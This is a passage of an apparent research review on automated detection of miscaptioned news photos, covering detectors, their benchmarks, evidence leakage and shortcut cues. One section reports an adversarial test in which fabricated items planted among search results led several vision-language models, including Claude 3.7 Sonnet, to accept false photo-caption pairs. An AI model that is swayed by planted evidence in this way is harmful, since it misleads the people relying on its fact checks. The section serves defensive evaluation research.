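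The method fails when the search doesn't find useful evidence. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested CCN and human workers on the same 100 pairs, with the same evidence. CCN was right 80% of the time, about as often as the average worker. The workers found about 12% of the pairs hard to verify. In some of these, the reverse image search had not found the photo, and the pictures found through the caption were unrelated or inconclusive.

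### SNIFFER: a verdict with reasons

CCN can show which search results had the most weight, but it does not explain its verdict. For *SNIFFER*, Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, to give both a verdict and an explanation. NewsCLIPpings has labels but no explanations, so they had GPT-4 write some. For each false pair, they gave GPT-4 the photo's own caption, the false pair's caption and a rough description of the picture instead of the picture itself, and asked for the most likely inconsistency. In one example, the photo's own caption names the British politician Chris Huhne and the new one names Urs Rohner, an executive at Credit Suisse, so the explanation is that the new caption names the wrong person. This produced 35,536 explanations for training.

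Before this step, Qi and colleagues trained InstructBLIP on about 368,000 news photos with their captions, because it tended to write "a man" where a news caption would give a name.

At test time, SNIFFER compares the photo with the caption in an internal check, using names that Google associates with the photo. In an external check, its language component compares the caption with text from pages found by reverse image search. The same component then combines the two findings into a verdict with reasons. In one example, the caption said that the politician Nick Clegg was in Oldham with two party colleagues. SNIFFER identified the man in the photo as the tennis player Tim Henman, and the pages from the search were about the funeral of another tennis player, Elena Baltacha. It rejected the pair on both grounds.

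SNIFFER scored 88.4% on NewsCLIPpings. InstructBLIP without further training scored 47.4% and caught only 4.6% of the false pairs. Training on the explanations alone raised the score to 82.5%, and adding the names from Google raised it to 87.6%. Removing the external check lowered the full system's score by only 0.2 points, to 88.2%. This comparison understates what the web contributes, because Google's names partly reflect the pages on which a photo has appeared. The text from those pages was also available for fewer than 60% of the pairs.

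Used alone, the external check was right 84.5% of the time. It caught 92.9% of the false pairs but accepted only 76.0% of the true ones. Qi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on true pairs to noisy search results, since a search may find nothing relevant even for genuine news.

### COVE: establishing the context before judging the caption

A fact-checker usually works out what a photo shows before deciding whether a caption is wrong. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) automates that order of work in six steps:

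1. The program searches by photo and by caption, as CCN does, and keeps the captions of pictures that closely match the photo.
2. It looks for Wikipedia entries on people, landmarks or products that the photo may show, and compares the photo with pictures from those entries.
3. A vision-language model describes the whole photo, the people in it and the separate objects.
4. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, uses this material to answer questions about the photo's source, date, location, purpose, people, objects and event. It answers "Unknown" if the evidence is insufficient.
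5. If the date or the location is missing, Llama 3 writes questions that might help to work it out, and the program looks for answers in Wikipedia. For example, knowing the event and the place may be enough to find the date.
6. Llama 3, or a smaller text model trained for the purpose, compares the caption with the completed context and gives a verdict.

The researchers tested COVE on NewsCLIPpings and on 5Pils-OOC, a set of 624 misused photos from the 5Pils collection of real cases. Each photo appears once with the false caption that circulated and once with a true caption that GPT-4 wrote from the fact-checkers' findings. RED-DOT and AITR in the table are earlier detectors trained on CLIP embeddings of each photo, its caption and the evidence. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

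| System | NewsCLIPpings | 5Pils-OOC | True captions in 5Pils-OOC | False captions in 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3 | 46.8 | 42.8 | 50.8 |
| AITR | 93.5 | 52.6 | 81.4 | 23.9 |
| SNIFFER | 88.4 | 56.3 | 86.4 | 26.1 |
| COVE with Llama 3 | 86.7 | 58.2 | 33.0 | 83.3 |
| COVE with the smaller model | 87.9 | 56.7 | 47.6 | 65.9 |
| COVE with Llama 3, given the correct context | 95.1 | 95.9 | 99.7 | 92.1 |

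COVE trails the other detectors on constructed pairs. It has the best score on real cases, but that score is poor, since random guessing would give 50%. Its two-point lead over SNIFFER on 1,248 pairs could easily be chance. The systems differ mainly in how often they accept a caption. SNIFFER accepted most captions, true or false, whereas COVE with Llama 3 rejected most.

The last row shows that the main difficulty is finding the context. Llama 3 recognised nearly all the false captions when it was given the correct context. Its 99.7% on true captions is less informative, because GPT-4 had written those captions from the same context. Without the correct context, COVE averaged only 0.07 for dates, on the scale where the exact year scores 1 and an error of one year scores 0.5. To keep the comparison fair, COVE used only the titles of the web pages and not their publication dates, which made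 the photos harder to date.

In a manual check, a third of COVE's mistakes on 5Pils-OOC came from irrelevant Wikipedia entries that CLIP had matched to the photo, while none of its mistakes on NewsCLIPpings did. Most of the photos in 5Pils-OOC show East Africa or South Asia, and the researchers point out that models like CLIP tend to do better on Western scenes.

### Evidence about the event and evidence about the photo

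Suppose a detector checks the X post about Pakistan's claim to have shot down an Indian Rafale. Searching for the text should find news reports of the claim, if Pakistan made it. But these reports don't cover the attached photo, which shows a crashed MiG-29. Showing that the photo is wrong requires a search using the photo itself, or a reader who can tell a MiG-29 from a Rafale.

Xiao and colleagues measured this effect in 2025 by giving GPT-4o one kind of evidence at a time for the same 240 posts from X. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. The last column covers only the fake posts whose photo came from a different event.

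| Evidence given to GPT-4o | All posts | Real posts | Fake posts | Fake posts with a photo from another event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8 | 50.8 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| pages found by the text | 87.1 | 97.5 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| pictures found by the text | 81.7 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| pages found by the image | 77.9 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 83.3 |
| pages found by questions that a model wrote about the post | 77.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 60.4 |

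Searching by the text gave the highest overall accuracy because it helped GPT-4o recognize real posts. The model had wrongly rejected about half of them when it had no web evidence, and news coverage confirmed nearly all of them. The same search made the model worse at detecting fake posts. Xiao and colleagues explain that strong confirmation of the text led it to withdraw correct verdicts of "fake".

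Part of the fall from 90.8% to 76.7% is less serious than it looks, because GPT-4o without evidence tended to answer "fake" and so caught many fake posts by default. Model-written questions hurt performance most when the photo came from another event. Most of these questions only paraphrased the post, and if they missed the real reason it was fake, the pages retrieved with them could lead GPT-4o to a confident wrong answer.

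Xiao and colleagues consider web pages found by searching with the image the best evidence against misused photos, although pictures found by searching with the caption score slightly higher in the last column. That column covers 48 posts, and the two scores differ by one post. The researchers base their preference on the model's stated confidence and on their own reading of its reasoning. Their reading is the better argument, because a model can be confident for bad reasons. They found that pictures retrieved with the caption often show a similar scene or the same person, as a misused photo usually does too. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* reports a related result on NewsCLIPpings, where adding pictures retrieved with the caption slightly lowered the accuracy of two large models.

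Adding the pages found by the image to those found by the text did not raise accuracy by itself. After the researchers filtered out untrustworthy websites, GPT-4o labelled 88.3% of the 240 posts correctly with or without the pages found by the image. A prompt that led the model through several steps raised its accuracy to 91.3% when it had both kinds of pages. It caught more of the fake posts (90.8%, up from 78.3%) but accepted fewer of the real ones (91.7%, down from 98.3%). On the other 2,160 posts in the benchmark, the same set-up reached 88.8%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and stronger models have replaced it, so these figures are a poor guide to the best accuracy possible now. A stronger model would still need evidence about the photo, unless it recognised the picture.

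Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues (2025), in *MERIT*, found the same pattern in a system that searches only by text. It runs on GPT-4o mini, asks questions about the headline and answers them from web pages. On MMFakeBench, removing this step lowered the detection of false text from 84.3% to 68.7%, but the detection of mismatched pairs only from 69.7% to 67.3%. Without the search, the system also accepted more authentic pairs (76.3% instead of 65.7%), and its average accuracy over true and false pairs was slightly higher.

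### Memorised events and leaked evidence

Xiao and colleagues chose posts newer than GPT-4o's training data, because a test of web evidence can mislead if the model can answer from its training alone. This precaution works less well for misused photos than for invented stories, because the photo is usually old. Even when the false claim is new, the training data may include the photo's original publication, and the model can then reject the claim without using the web evidence.

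*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examines how well using new claims prevents contamination. It has a language model write a fact-checking article from the claim alone, then extracts the evidence sentences from both this article and the real one. Overlap between the two sets would suggest that the model already knew the relevant facts, even though the claim was new.

*RW-Post* (2026) is a benchmark built from Snopes articles published from 2017 to 2024. It tests a model with only the post and its image, with the post and a fixed set of evidence, or with web search under rules meant to prevent leaks. Comparing the results helps separate what the model remembers from how well it reads evidence and how well it searches. A high score without evidence may mean the model has memorised the cases, which is quite possible for articles this old.

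Leaked evidence is a separate problem because it affects even a model with no memory of the case. In benchmarks made from news, the search may return the article the test item came from. Only true captions then match a page word for word, so a detector can look for that match and ignore everything else. For the true pairs, Abdelnabi and colleagues dropped any search result from the same website that had either the same caption, ignoring capitals and punctuation, or the same picture. They found identical pictures with perceptual hashing, which gives each picture a fingerprint that barely changes with resizing or compression.

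When the researchers retrained an intermediate version of CCN on the filtered data, its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.3%. They did not consider this drop significant, though it means about a quarter more errors. Other improvements raised the final accuracy to 84.7%. The filter leaves some matches in place, such as the same agency photo and caption on another newspaper's site.

COVE deliberately accepts a caption without further checks if it appears word for word on a page found by reverse image search. Two similar rules cover captions whose own pictures closely match the photo or clearly differ from it. On a sample of 1,500 pairs from NewsCLIPpings, removing the three rules lowered COVE's accuracy from 88.3% to 84.2%. The first rule suits a benchmark in which newspapers wrote every caption. On social media, it would also accept a false caption that several websites had copied along with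 the photo.

When a detector searches the web for evidence about a real case, it may find a published fact check that gives the answer. Xiao and colleagues block the websites from which they collected their data. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) describes WebFC, a test set of recent claims for which the researchers excluded all pages by fact-checking organisations. Newspapers can still repeat the fact checkers' verdicts on pages that aren't blocked. Xiao and colleagues' detector scored 89.2% on 1,200 claims that Snopes checked between July 2024 and July 2025, but some of the pages it retrieved may have reported Snopes's findings.

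Blocking fact-checking sites also makes the test less like ordinary use, because false claims often return and a person checking a post would want to find any existing fact check. But a test without fact checks better measures how a detector handles a claim that nobody has checked yet.

### Machine-made news and planted evidence

Reverse image search works only if the picture has appeared somewhere before. In *Drifting Away from Truth* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a generator has just made the picture. They took 2,000 true and 2,000 false photo-caption pairs from NewsCLIPpings and produced variants for DriftBench, a benchmark of 16,000 items. GPT-4o rephrased captions or turned them into false stories, and an image generator made new versions of the photos or new pictures to go with the false stories.

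The researchers tested three general models and three systems designed to detect misinformation (CMIE, SNIFFER and LEMMA). Rephrasing the text made little difference, but replacing the photo lowered every system's accuracy by 10 to 19 percentage points. In a further test, they kept the new photos and added fabricated items to the search results. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| System | Original pairs | Generated version of the photo | Generated version and planted evidence |
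|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.3 | 64.4 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.7 | 63.7 | 37.2 |
| CMIE | 90.9 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| SNIFFER | 84.3 | 73.5 | 70.3 |
| LEMMA | 79.6 | 68.9 | 41.9 |

The general models lost most of their accuracy on pairs labelled real. GPT-4o mini correctly classified 75.6% of these with the original photos but only 35.7% with the generated versions. One caption was about a 27-year-old known for his partying who was returning to Afghanistan. With the original photo, the search results confirmed that the man was Prince Harry, and GPT-4o mini classified the pair as real. With the generated version, it identified only a soldier and a military helicopter and classified the pair as misinformation.

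It's debatable whether this was a mistake. Li, Wu and colleagues count a generated version as real news because it keeps the meaning of the original, and three graduate students agreed that nearly all the versions did. But the generated picture is not a photo of Prince Harry in Afghanistan, and a newspaper that printed it as one would mislead its readers. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from justified suspicion of generated pictures.

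The results with planted evidence are harder to excuse, because the attack pushed three systems below 50% accuracy. In one false pair, the caption described the racehorse trainer Nicky Henderson with his Cheltenham Gold Cup winner, Bobs Worth, but the picture showed a different horse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected the pair. Li, Wu and colleagues then added a fabricated title about Henderson celebrating the win with his horse, and the model accepted the pair. The title described the event in the caption but gave no evidence that the horse in the picture was Bobs Worth.

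Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that the specialised systems were steadier than the general models because they filter their evidence. SNIFFER and CMIE fit this conclusion, but LEMMA, also a specialised system, lost 27 points, more than any other system, while Claude, a general model, lost only 5.7. The researchers placed the fabricated items directly among the search results, so the test measures the damage they do once a search returns them, not how easily an attacker could get them there. The newest general model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025.

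### Whether the evidence and explanations help readers

In a second study by Abdelnabi and colleagues, workers judged the same 100 pairs using either the search results to which CCN gave the most weight or those to which it gave the least. They were right 86.2% of the time with the highest-weighted results and 77.7% with the lowest-weighted ones, so CCN's weights helped to pick out useful evidence.

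Qi and colleagues asked ten people to judge 20 photo-caption pairs before and after reading SNIFFER's explanation. Readers who had wrongly believed a pair changed their minds 87% of the time. However, all 20 pairs were false, so anyone who trusted the program would nearly always have been right. The test can't show whether readers would follow a wrong explanation.

COVE tested whether explaining one false caption for a photo helps people judge later captions for the same photo. Six students judged 90 new captions, 68 of them false. Three students received SNIFFER's explanations for an earlier caption, and their majority-vote accuracy rose from 38.9% to 60.0%. The other three received the context that COVE had predicted, and theirs rose from 34.4% to 85.6%. Calling every caption false would have scored 75.6%, so only the students with COVE's context did better. COVE's context probably helped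 more because it includes facts that the earlier caption did not mention, such as the date, while SNIFFER names a single inconsistency.

Jaidka and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in the United States, India and Singapore between October 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned participants to see unrelated news, links to sources, a written fact check, or a chatbot modelled on SNIFFER's checks. The chatbot asked participants whether the picture matched the caption, went through the evidence and the source with them, and then gave its verdict. It followed a fixed script and ran on Llama 3.1, a language model that can't process pictures, so SNIFFER's 88.4% accuracy on NewsCLIPpings doesn't measure the chatbot's accuracy.

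Immediately afterwards, participants who had used the chatbot were slightly better at telling true claims from false ones than those who saw unrelated news. The gain was about 0.07 points on a five-point scale, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The links and the written fact check had smaller effects that could have been chance. These results don't show that the chatbot works better than a written fact check, because the difference between those two groups was very small. All three kinds of help made people less willing to share the false claims, by almost the same amount.

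A week later, Jaidka and colleagues tested 2,142 of the participants again without help. No group had kept a significant advantage. Compared with the participants who had seen unrelated news, the chatbot group had lost about 0.10 points since the first test, roughly as much as it had gained. This loss was not quite statistically significant, but the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

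Jaidka and colleagues suspect that the chatbot did some harm in India, where its users also declined on claims they had never discussed with it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the benefit faded. The decline in India was clearest when the researchers used each person's last false item in the first test as the baseline, and the estimate based on all items had little statistical power. In the United States, where the first test took place just before the presidential election, none of the three kinds of help changed how willing people were to share false claims.

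## Shortcuts that raise a detector's score without checking the facts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts an item's label without showing whether the photo and the text belong together. A detector trained on labelled examples tends to use such patterns, because training rewards correct labels however the detector arrives at them. Researchers usually expose shortcuts by withholding part of the input. If a model that never sees the photo scores as well as one that does, the second model's score isn't evidence that it compares the photo with the text.

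### Names that reveal the swap

Luo and colleagues ran this test on TamperedNews. They trained the language model BERT on the names alone. For each article, it had to choose between the original names and the altered ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The table compares BERT's accuracy with that of the photo-based system by Müller-Budack and colleagues.

| Names replaced | BERT, names only | Photo compared with web pictures |
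|---|---|---|
| People, by others of the same gender and citizenship | 90% | 93% |
| Places, by others 25 to 200 km away (outdoor photos) | 96% | 76% |

A model can learn to spot an altered list of names partly from which names appear together. Names in one news story usually belong together, as Obama, Cameron, Brussels and Scotland do in the article about the news conference. The program replaces each name separately, so the altered list might put Tom Hanks beside Andy Murray. BERT was pretrained on a large amount of text and would have learned something about which names tend to occur together.

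Fame is probably another clue. Suppose Obama appears in 1,000 articles and a little-known senator in 10, and the program picks replacements from a pool in which everyone is equally likely to be chosen. The two would appear equally often as replacements, but Obama would be the original name 100 times as often as the senator. A model could do well by choosing the list with the more famous names.

The rule for nearby places may even strengthen this clue, because most towns within 200 km of a capital are in the news less often than the capital. The rule makes the photo harder to use but doesn't hide which name is more newsworthy. This would explain why BERT did better on places than on people while the photo-based system did much worse.

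The comparison is uneven because BERT was trained on altered articles and the photo-based system was not. The photo-based system could not have learned which names a program tends to insert, so the result does not undermine its scores, but it is a reason for caution about any detector trained on TamperedNews. The vision-language models that Tahmasebi and colleagues tested were also fairly safe from this shortcut, since each question contained a single name, although a famous name might still have made a "yes" more likely.

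### Captions by different writers

COSMOS has a similar problem with whole captions, because journalists wrote the true ones and Snopes staff summarised the false ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained detectors on several other datasets and tested them on COSMOS. They built three versions of each detector. The first received only the caption's embedding, the second received the photo and caption embeddings joined into one list, and the third used attention, a mechanism by which a network weighs each input in the light of the other. The table shows accuracy in percent.

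| Training data | Caption only | Photo and caption, joined | Photo and caption, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings (matched by caption) | 50.0 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| R-NESt (random name swaps) | 59.5 | 54.1 | 55.2 |
| Fakeddit (Reddit posts) | 61.7 | 57.9 | 52.5 |
| CHASMA | 67.6 | 60.3 | 58.9 |
| CHASMA-D | 72.6 | 66.9 | 61.8 |

The highest score, 72.6%, came from a model that used only the caption. Adding the photo lowered the score by about 6 points in the simpler version and 11 in the version with attention. When trained on NewsCLIPpings, the caption-only model scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

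The caption-only version did better only when the false training captions were written differently from the true ones. A model trained on CHASMA-D can learn to tell a newspaper caption from a Reddit title, which also helps on COSMOS. Papadopoulos and colleagues show that the attention model gave opposite labels to two false COSMOS pairs whose captions differed only in minor wording, whereas a detector that had checked the facts would have given both the same label.

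Style may not be the whole explanation. Roughly four in ten of the false COSMOS items that the researchers sampled paired a false claim with a loosely related photo. A caption-only model with some knowledge of the world could judge a few of these on the facts, and the experiment does not separate that ability from sensitivity to style.

### A benchmark that punctuation nearly solves

Khatiwada traced the cue much more precisely in NepOOC-M, the Nepali-English benchmark on which access to the photos did not help. Of the true captions, 97.8% end with a full stop or a danda, the vertical stroke that ends a Nepali sentence, compared with 10.8% of the false ones. Labeling captions true if they end with either mark and false otherwise would be right on 93.5% of the benchmark. The best caption-only model, a multilingual version of BERT, did only slightly better.

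The pattern probably comes from the fact-checking articles, which supplied most of the captions word for word. A fact-checker explains the true story in full sentences but may quote the false claim as a headline or a phrase. The true captions are also longer, averaging 108 characters against 72 for the false ones. But length is a much weaker cue, and a classifier that used only length had a macro-F1 of 68.3%.

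In 27 of the 545 items, the true and false captions differ at most in punctuation and spacing. They also share a photo, so even a perfect fact-checker could not tell which is which. Some captions also contain the fact-checkers' verdicts. Phrases such as "misleading" or "claim is false" occur in 16.3% of the false captions and in 30.1% of the true ones, where they are part of the fact-checker's account of the photo.

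The best model with access to photos combined the same language model with an image network. Khatiwada tested whether it used the photos by giving it photos from other items or plain black images. At most one of its 228 verdicts changed. Both models were also close to their final scores after training on only 94 pairs of captions, which is consistent with their relying on a cue as simple as a full stop.

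After retraining on captions without punctuation, the caption-only model still reached 73.9% and the one with photos 72.6%, so the photos did not make up for the missing punctuation. Both figures are above chance and the 66% to 67% that simpler classifiers reached on the same stripped captions. The remaining signal could be knowledge of the events or further habits of style.

Testing on publishers left out of training, a common safeguard, would not have revealed the problem. Khatiwada trained a classifier on punctuation and similar features, leaving out one publisher at a time, and then tested it on that publisher. It still scored 98.8% on captions from nepalfactcheck.org and 96.3% on those from techpana.com, presumably because all the captions had gone through the same collection process.

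### Photos that decide the verdict

In the VMU-Twitter dataset, a detector can predict the label from the photo alone. The dataset was designed for a 2016 image-verification challenge and later became a popular test for detectors that use both images and text. Its training set has 16,440 tweets about only 410 images, or about 40 tweets per image. The test set has 1,090 tweets about 104 images. A large share of the false items involve edited or digitally created images.

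Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a model on the images alone, and it labelled 83.7% of the test tweets correctly. That was higher than the scores of five published systems from 2018 to 2022 that used both image and text, which ranged from 71.5% to 83.1%. The researchers' own detectors scored 80.5% and 79.7% with both inputs and 74.7% with the text alone. When the researchers paired one image with its own tweet and then with two unrelated tweets, their attention model labelled every pair "true".

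With only 104 images and 1,090 tweets in the test data, getting one more image right adds about one percentage point. The 0.6-point lead over the best earlier system therefore equals less than one image, and the systems also used different encoders. Several earlier groups had chosen their settings using the test data. When Papadopoulos and colleagues corrected this in their own models, the image-only version scored 81.0% and the versions with both inputs scored 77.3% and 76.7%, a gap of about four images. The results more firmly support the conclusion that adding the tweets did not help.

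Recognising a forged picture is useful, but an image-only model has to give the same label to a tweet that spreads the picture and to one that exposes it as fake.

A later study, *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite imbalance on the same Twitter collection. It tested five detectors by removing or swapping one input at a time, on that collection and on two others: Weibo, a set of Chinese social media posts, and GossipCop, a set of celebrity news. On all three, the detectors lost far more accuracy without the text than without the image. In most cases, replacing each photo with one from another post made no significant difference.

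The two studies used different networks, so which input dominates depends on the detector as well as the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that text is more informative because it tells the whole story, while a photo shows one scene. They had an image generator illustrate successive parts of the text and gave these pictures to the detector as well. This improved the scores, but pictures generated from the text can't show whether the original photo belongs to the story. If a detector does equally well when the photo is replaced with one from another post, it isn't comparing the photo with the text.

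### When a search returns the source of a true pair

A detector can also compare the photo, the caption and the web evidence without checking any facts. *Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) introduces a deliberately simple detector, MUSE, to test how well such comparisons work alone. MUSE uses the search results that Abdelnabi and colleagues collected for NewsCLIPpings. It keeps the image most similar to the photo from those found by searching with the caption, and the text most similar to the caption from those found by searching with the photo.

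MUSE compares the photo, the caption, one web picture and one web text. It computes the cosine similarity of each of the six possible pairs from their CLIP embeddings. A standard classifier then learns to predict the label from these six numbers, without access to the words or pixels.

A small neural network trained on only the six similarities scored 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings. Even a single decision tree, which only applies a series of thresholds to the similarities, matched SNIFFER's 88.4%. The researchers' larger network, AITR, used the embeddings as well as the six similarities and reached 93.3%.

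The median similarities show what the classifier learns on NewsCLIPpings and what it meets in VERITE.

| Benchmark and type of pair | Photo and caption | Photo and web picture | Caption and web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings, true | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| NewsCLIPpings, mismatched | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, true | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, mismatched | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| VERITE, miscaptioned | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

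The large gaps on NewsCLIPpings arise because every true pair came from one of four large news outlets, all prominent in search results. Searching with a true pair's caption tends to return the article's own photo, and searching with its photo tends to return the article's own caption. For a mismatched pair, the same searches tend to return the caption's original photo and the photo's original caption, neither of which resembles its counterpart in the pair being checked.

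The median similarity between the photo and the best-matching web picture was 0.91, which suggests that many close copies survived the filter Abdelnabi and colleagues applied. Papadopoulos and colleagues think the searches very likely returned the source article or a closely related one.

The pattern is easy to learn. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, kept nearly all its accuracy when trained on 710 pairs, 1% of the training data, and its accuracy did not collapse even with 36. The similarity between the web picture and the web text alone gave 68.7% accuracy, although neither belongs to the pair being tested. This similarity reflects whether the two searches found the same story.

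A detector that used only the similarity between photo and caption, with no web evidence, scored 80.7%. Luo and colleagues had filtered the pairs with a small version of CLIP, but that filter does little to stop the shortcut from working with the larger version in MUSE.

A score near 90% on NewsCLIPpings is therefore not evidence that a system does more than rely on similarity. These findings don't prove that SNIFFER or other complex systems rely on it in the same way.

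### Why the same detector accepts false captions

MUSE's heuristic works moderately well on real photos with mismatched captions, correctly classifying 80.5% of the true and mismatched pairs in VERITE. On the true and miscaptioned pairs, its accuracy was 51.2%, about the same as guessing. It flagged 12.4% of the miscaptioned images and 10.1% of the true pairs, so it hardly distinguished between them. AITR's results were similar, with 51.8% accuracy and 13.0% of the miscaptioned images flagged.

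A simplified version of the rule shows why. It sets its thresholds at the midpoints between the medians for true and mismatched pairs on NewsCLIPpings (0.23, 0.80 and 0.475) and accepts a pair that passes at least two of the three.

- A typical true pair in VERITE has 0.31, 0.83 and 0.32. It passes the first two thresholds, and the rule accepts it.
- A typical mismatched pair has 0.24, 0.69 and 0.28. It passes only the first, and the rule rejects it.
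- A typical miscaptioned pair has 0.29, 0.82 and 0.46. It passes the first two, and the rule accepts it.

A miscaptioned image matches most of its caption, as the photo of rubbish at Glastonbury does. Searching with the photo also finds the right picture's history, but the classifier reduces that history to one number.

In the last column of the table, the false captions match the web text better than the true ones do, so treating a close match as evidence of truth would be misleading. This is probably because the false claims circulated with the photos, so pages about the photos repeat them. Some of these pages may be fact checks that quote a claim to refute it, and cosine similarity does not distinguish quoting a claim from supporting it.

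Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend that researchers train on miscaptioned images as well as mismatched pairs, and that they guard against leaked evidence. *RAEGNet* (2026), for example, separates evidence published before a news item from evidence published after it, then applies automatic filters and has a language model remove anything that directly or indirectly gives a verdict on the claim. Material doesn't count as leaked just because it is recent. Removing verdicts would not be enough to stop MUSE, since the source article of a true pair contains no verdict. The evidence would also have to exclude that article and any copies.

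### What balancing prevents

Balancing the data is the main defence against clues in the text or the photo alone. NewsCLIPpings balances its captions, which holds caption-only models to 50%. NepOOC-M balances its photos instead, and photo-only models scored between 33.3% and 49.8% in macro-F1. A model that gives every item the same answer scores 33.3%, the average of an F1 of 66.7% for one label and 0% for the other. However, punctuation in the NepOOC-M captions still revealed the label. Balancing the captions in NewsCLIPpings also didn't stop MUSE from using another shortcut, which relies on how well the parts of a pair fit together.

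VERITE partly balances its photos and captions. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the three versions of their detector on eight combinations of data and tested them on VERITE's three classes. The attention model averaged 49.5%, the caption-only model 38.9% and the photo-only model 34.6%. Unlike on COSMOS, a model had to use both the photo and the caption to do well, and attention improved results in most of the eight combinations.

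The researchers then deliberately undid the balancing by dividing VERITE into two tests, one comparing true pairs with mismatched pairs and the other comparing true pairs with miscaptioned ones. Only the second test removes the balance on captions. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the caption-only model and the attention model.

| Training data | True or mismatched: caption only | True or mismatched: both inputs | True or miscaptioned: caption only | True or miscaptioned: both inputs |
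|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit | 50.4 | 48.3 | 58.7 | 53.6 |
| CHASMA-D | 50.4 | 52.0 | 64.8 | 58.4 |
| R-NESt | 50.0 | 67.2 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| NewsCLIPpings (matched by caption) | 46.5 | 72.0 | 50.0 | 54.6 |
| R-NESt, CHASMA-D and NewsCLIPpings | 50.6 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 61.2 |

The text shortcut appeared again in the test with miscaptioned images. The model trained on CHASMA-D again did best without the photo, scoring 64.8%, compared with 58.4% with attention and 64.5% with the two embeddings joined. The effect was smaller than on COSMOS, probably because the researchers had left out false claims with decorative photos and rewritten the captions. Rewriting evidently did not remove every difference between true and false captions.

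Papadopoulos and colleagues advise against such split tests for this reason, but their later results for MUSE and AITR come from these same two tests. The split helped there because a single score would have hidden the failure on miscaptioned images. A shortcut can only inflate a score, so 51.2% is believable without further checks. A score of 65% on the same test would need a caption-only score for comparison.

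### Looking for bias one item at a time

A caption-only score covers a whole benchmark, so it doesn't show which items allow the shortcut. For *VERITE*, people decided case by case which items to exclude, which is slow. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, tried to automate the decision for Fakeddit and MMFakeBench by sorting items into those that can be judged from the image alone, those that can be judged from the text alone, and those that need both. One of their examples reads "Adolf Hitler comes back to life", which is false whatever photo accompanies it.

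They combine three measures by majority vote. One compares the attention that a vision-language model pays to the image and to the text when it produces its answer. Another estimates how the verdict would change if the main content of the image or the text were missing. The remaining one uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward fairly among players. Let $V$ be the number of inputs a model received if its verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong. The contributions of the image $I$ and the text $T$ are

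$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[V(I) + V(I,T) - V(T)], \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[V(T) + V(I,T) - V(I)].$$

If the image-only model is right, the text-only model is wrong and the model that uses both is right, then the image's contribution is $\phi_I = 1.5$, the text's is $\phi_T = 0.5$, and the item counts as biased towards the image. An item with equal contributions counts as balanced.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives $\phi_I - \phi_T = V(I) - V(T)$, so the verdict of the model given both inputs cancels out. An item therefore counts as balanced whenever the image-only and text-only models are both right or both wrong. When both are right, the image or the text alone is enough, so the item does not require both. This matters for Fakeddit, where the detectors of Papadopoulos and colleagues scored 90.9% with the text alone, 90.1% with the image alone and 95.1% with both.

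Three people judged 300 items from each benchmark and considered 75% of the Fakeddit items and 74% of the MMFakeBench items balanced. The vote agreed with them on 79.3% of the Fakeddit items and 83.3% of the MMFakeBench items, only modestly better than calling every item balanced. Each of the three measures alone did worse than calling every item balanced on both benchmarks. Replacing one of the detectors behind the vote reduced agreement to as low as 68.3% on Fakeddit and 60.0% on MMFakeBench.

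The automatic labels are too unstable to clean a benchmark without human review. The human judgements are limited in a different way. People judged whether someone who understands an item would need both its image and its text, but a model may classify the item correctly from the style of a Reddit title. Models given only the image or only the text score high on Fakeddit, which suggests that this happens often.

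### When a cue in the text is real evidence

Some text cues are worth learning. "Adolf Hitler comes back to life" is false because of what it claims, and a detector should reject it without looking at the photo. A missing full stop in NepOOC-M has no bearing on whether the claim is true, and anyone could remove that cue by adding the full stop. Cues such as a breathless tone fall in between, since they may well be more common in false posts but also occur in true ones.

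*Truth over Tricks* (2025) tests such cues in text-only detection. It treats sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a language model) as possible shortcuts, and changes how they relate to the label between the training and test data. For example, if fake stories are emotional in training and calm in testing, a detector that relied on emotion will fail, but one that relied on the content of the claims should not.

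Testing on items from a new source can also expose a shortcut, but only if the cue no longer works there. The punctuation pattern in NepOOC-M survived a change of publisher. Editing the captions directly is more reliable. A detector's verdict should stay the same when a caption is rephrased or gains a full stop, but should change when the date under the Glastonbury photo is changed from 2015 to 2022. A caption-only model will usually fail the date test, because both years look equally plausible in the text.

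The implausible names in TamperedNews are a harder case. A careful reader would be right to doubt a tennis player in Cameron's place, but a person forging the same article would probably choose another politician. An implausible name is therefore evidence that this program edited the text, and a detector that relies on it will be of little use against a human forger.

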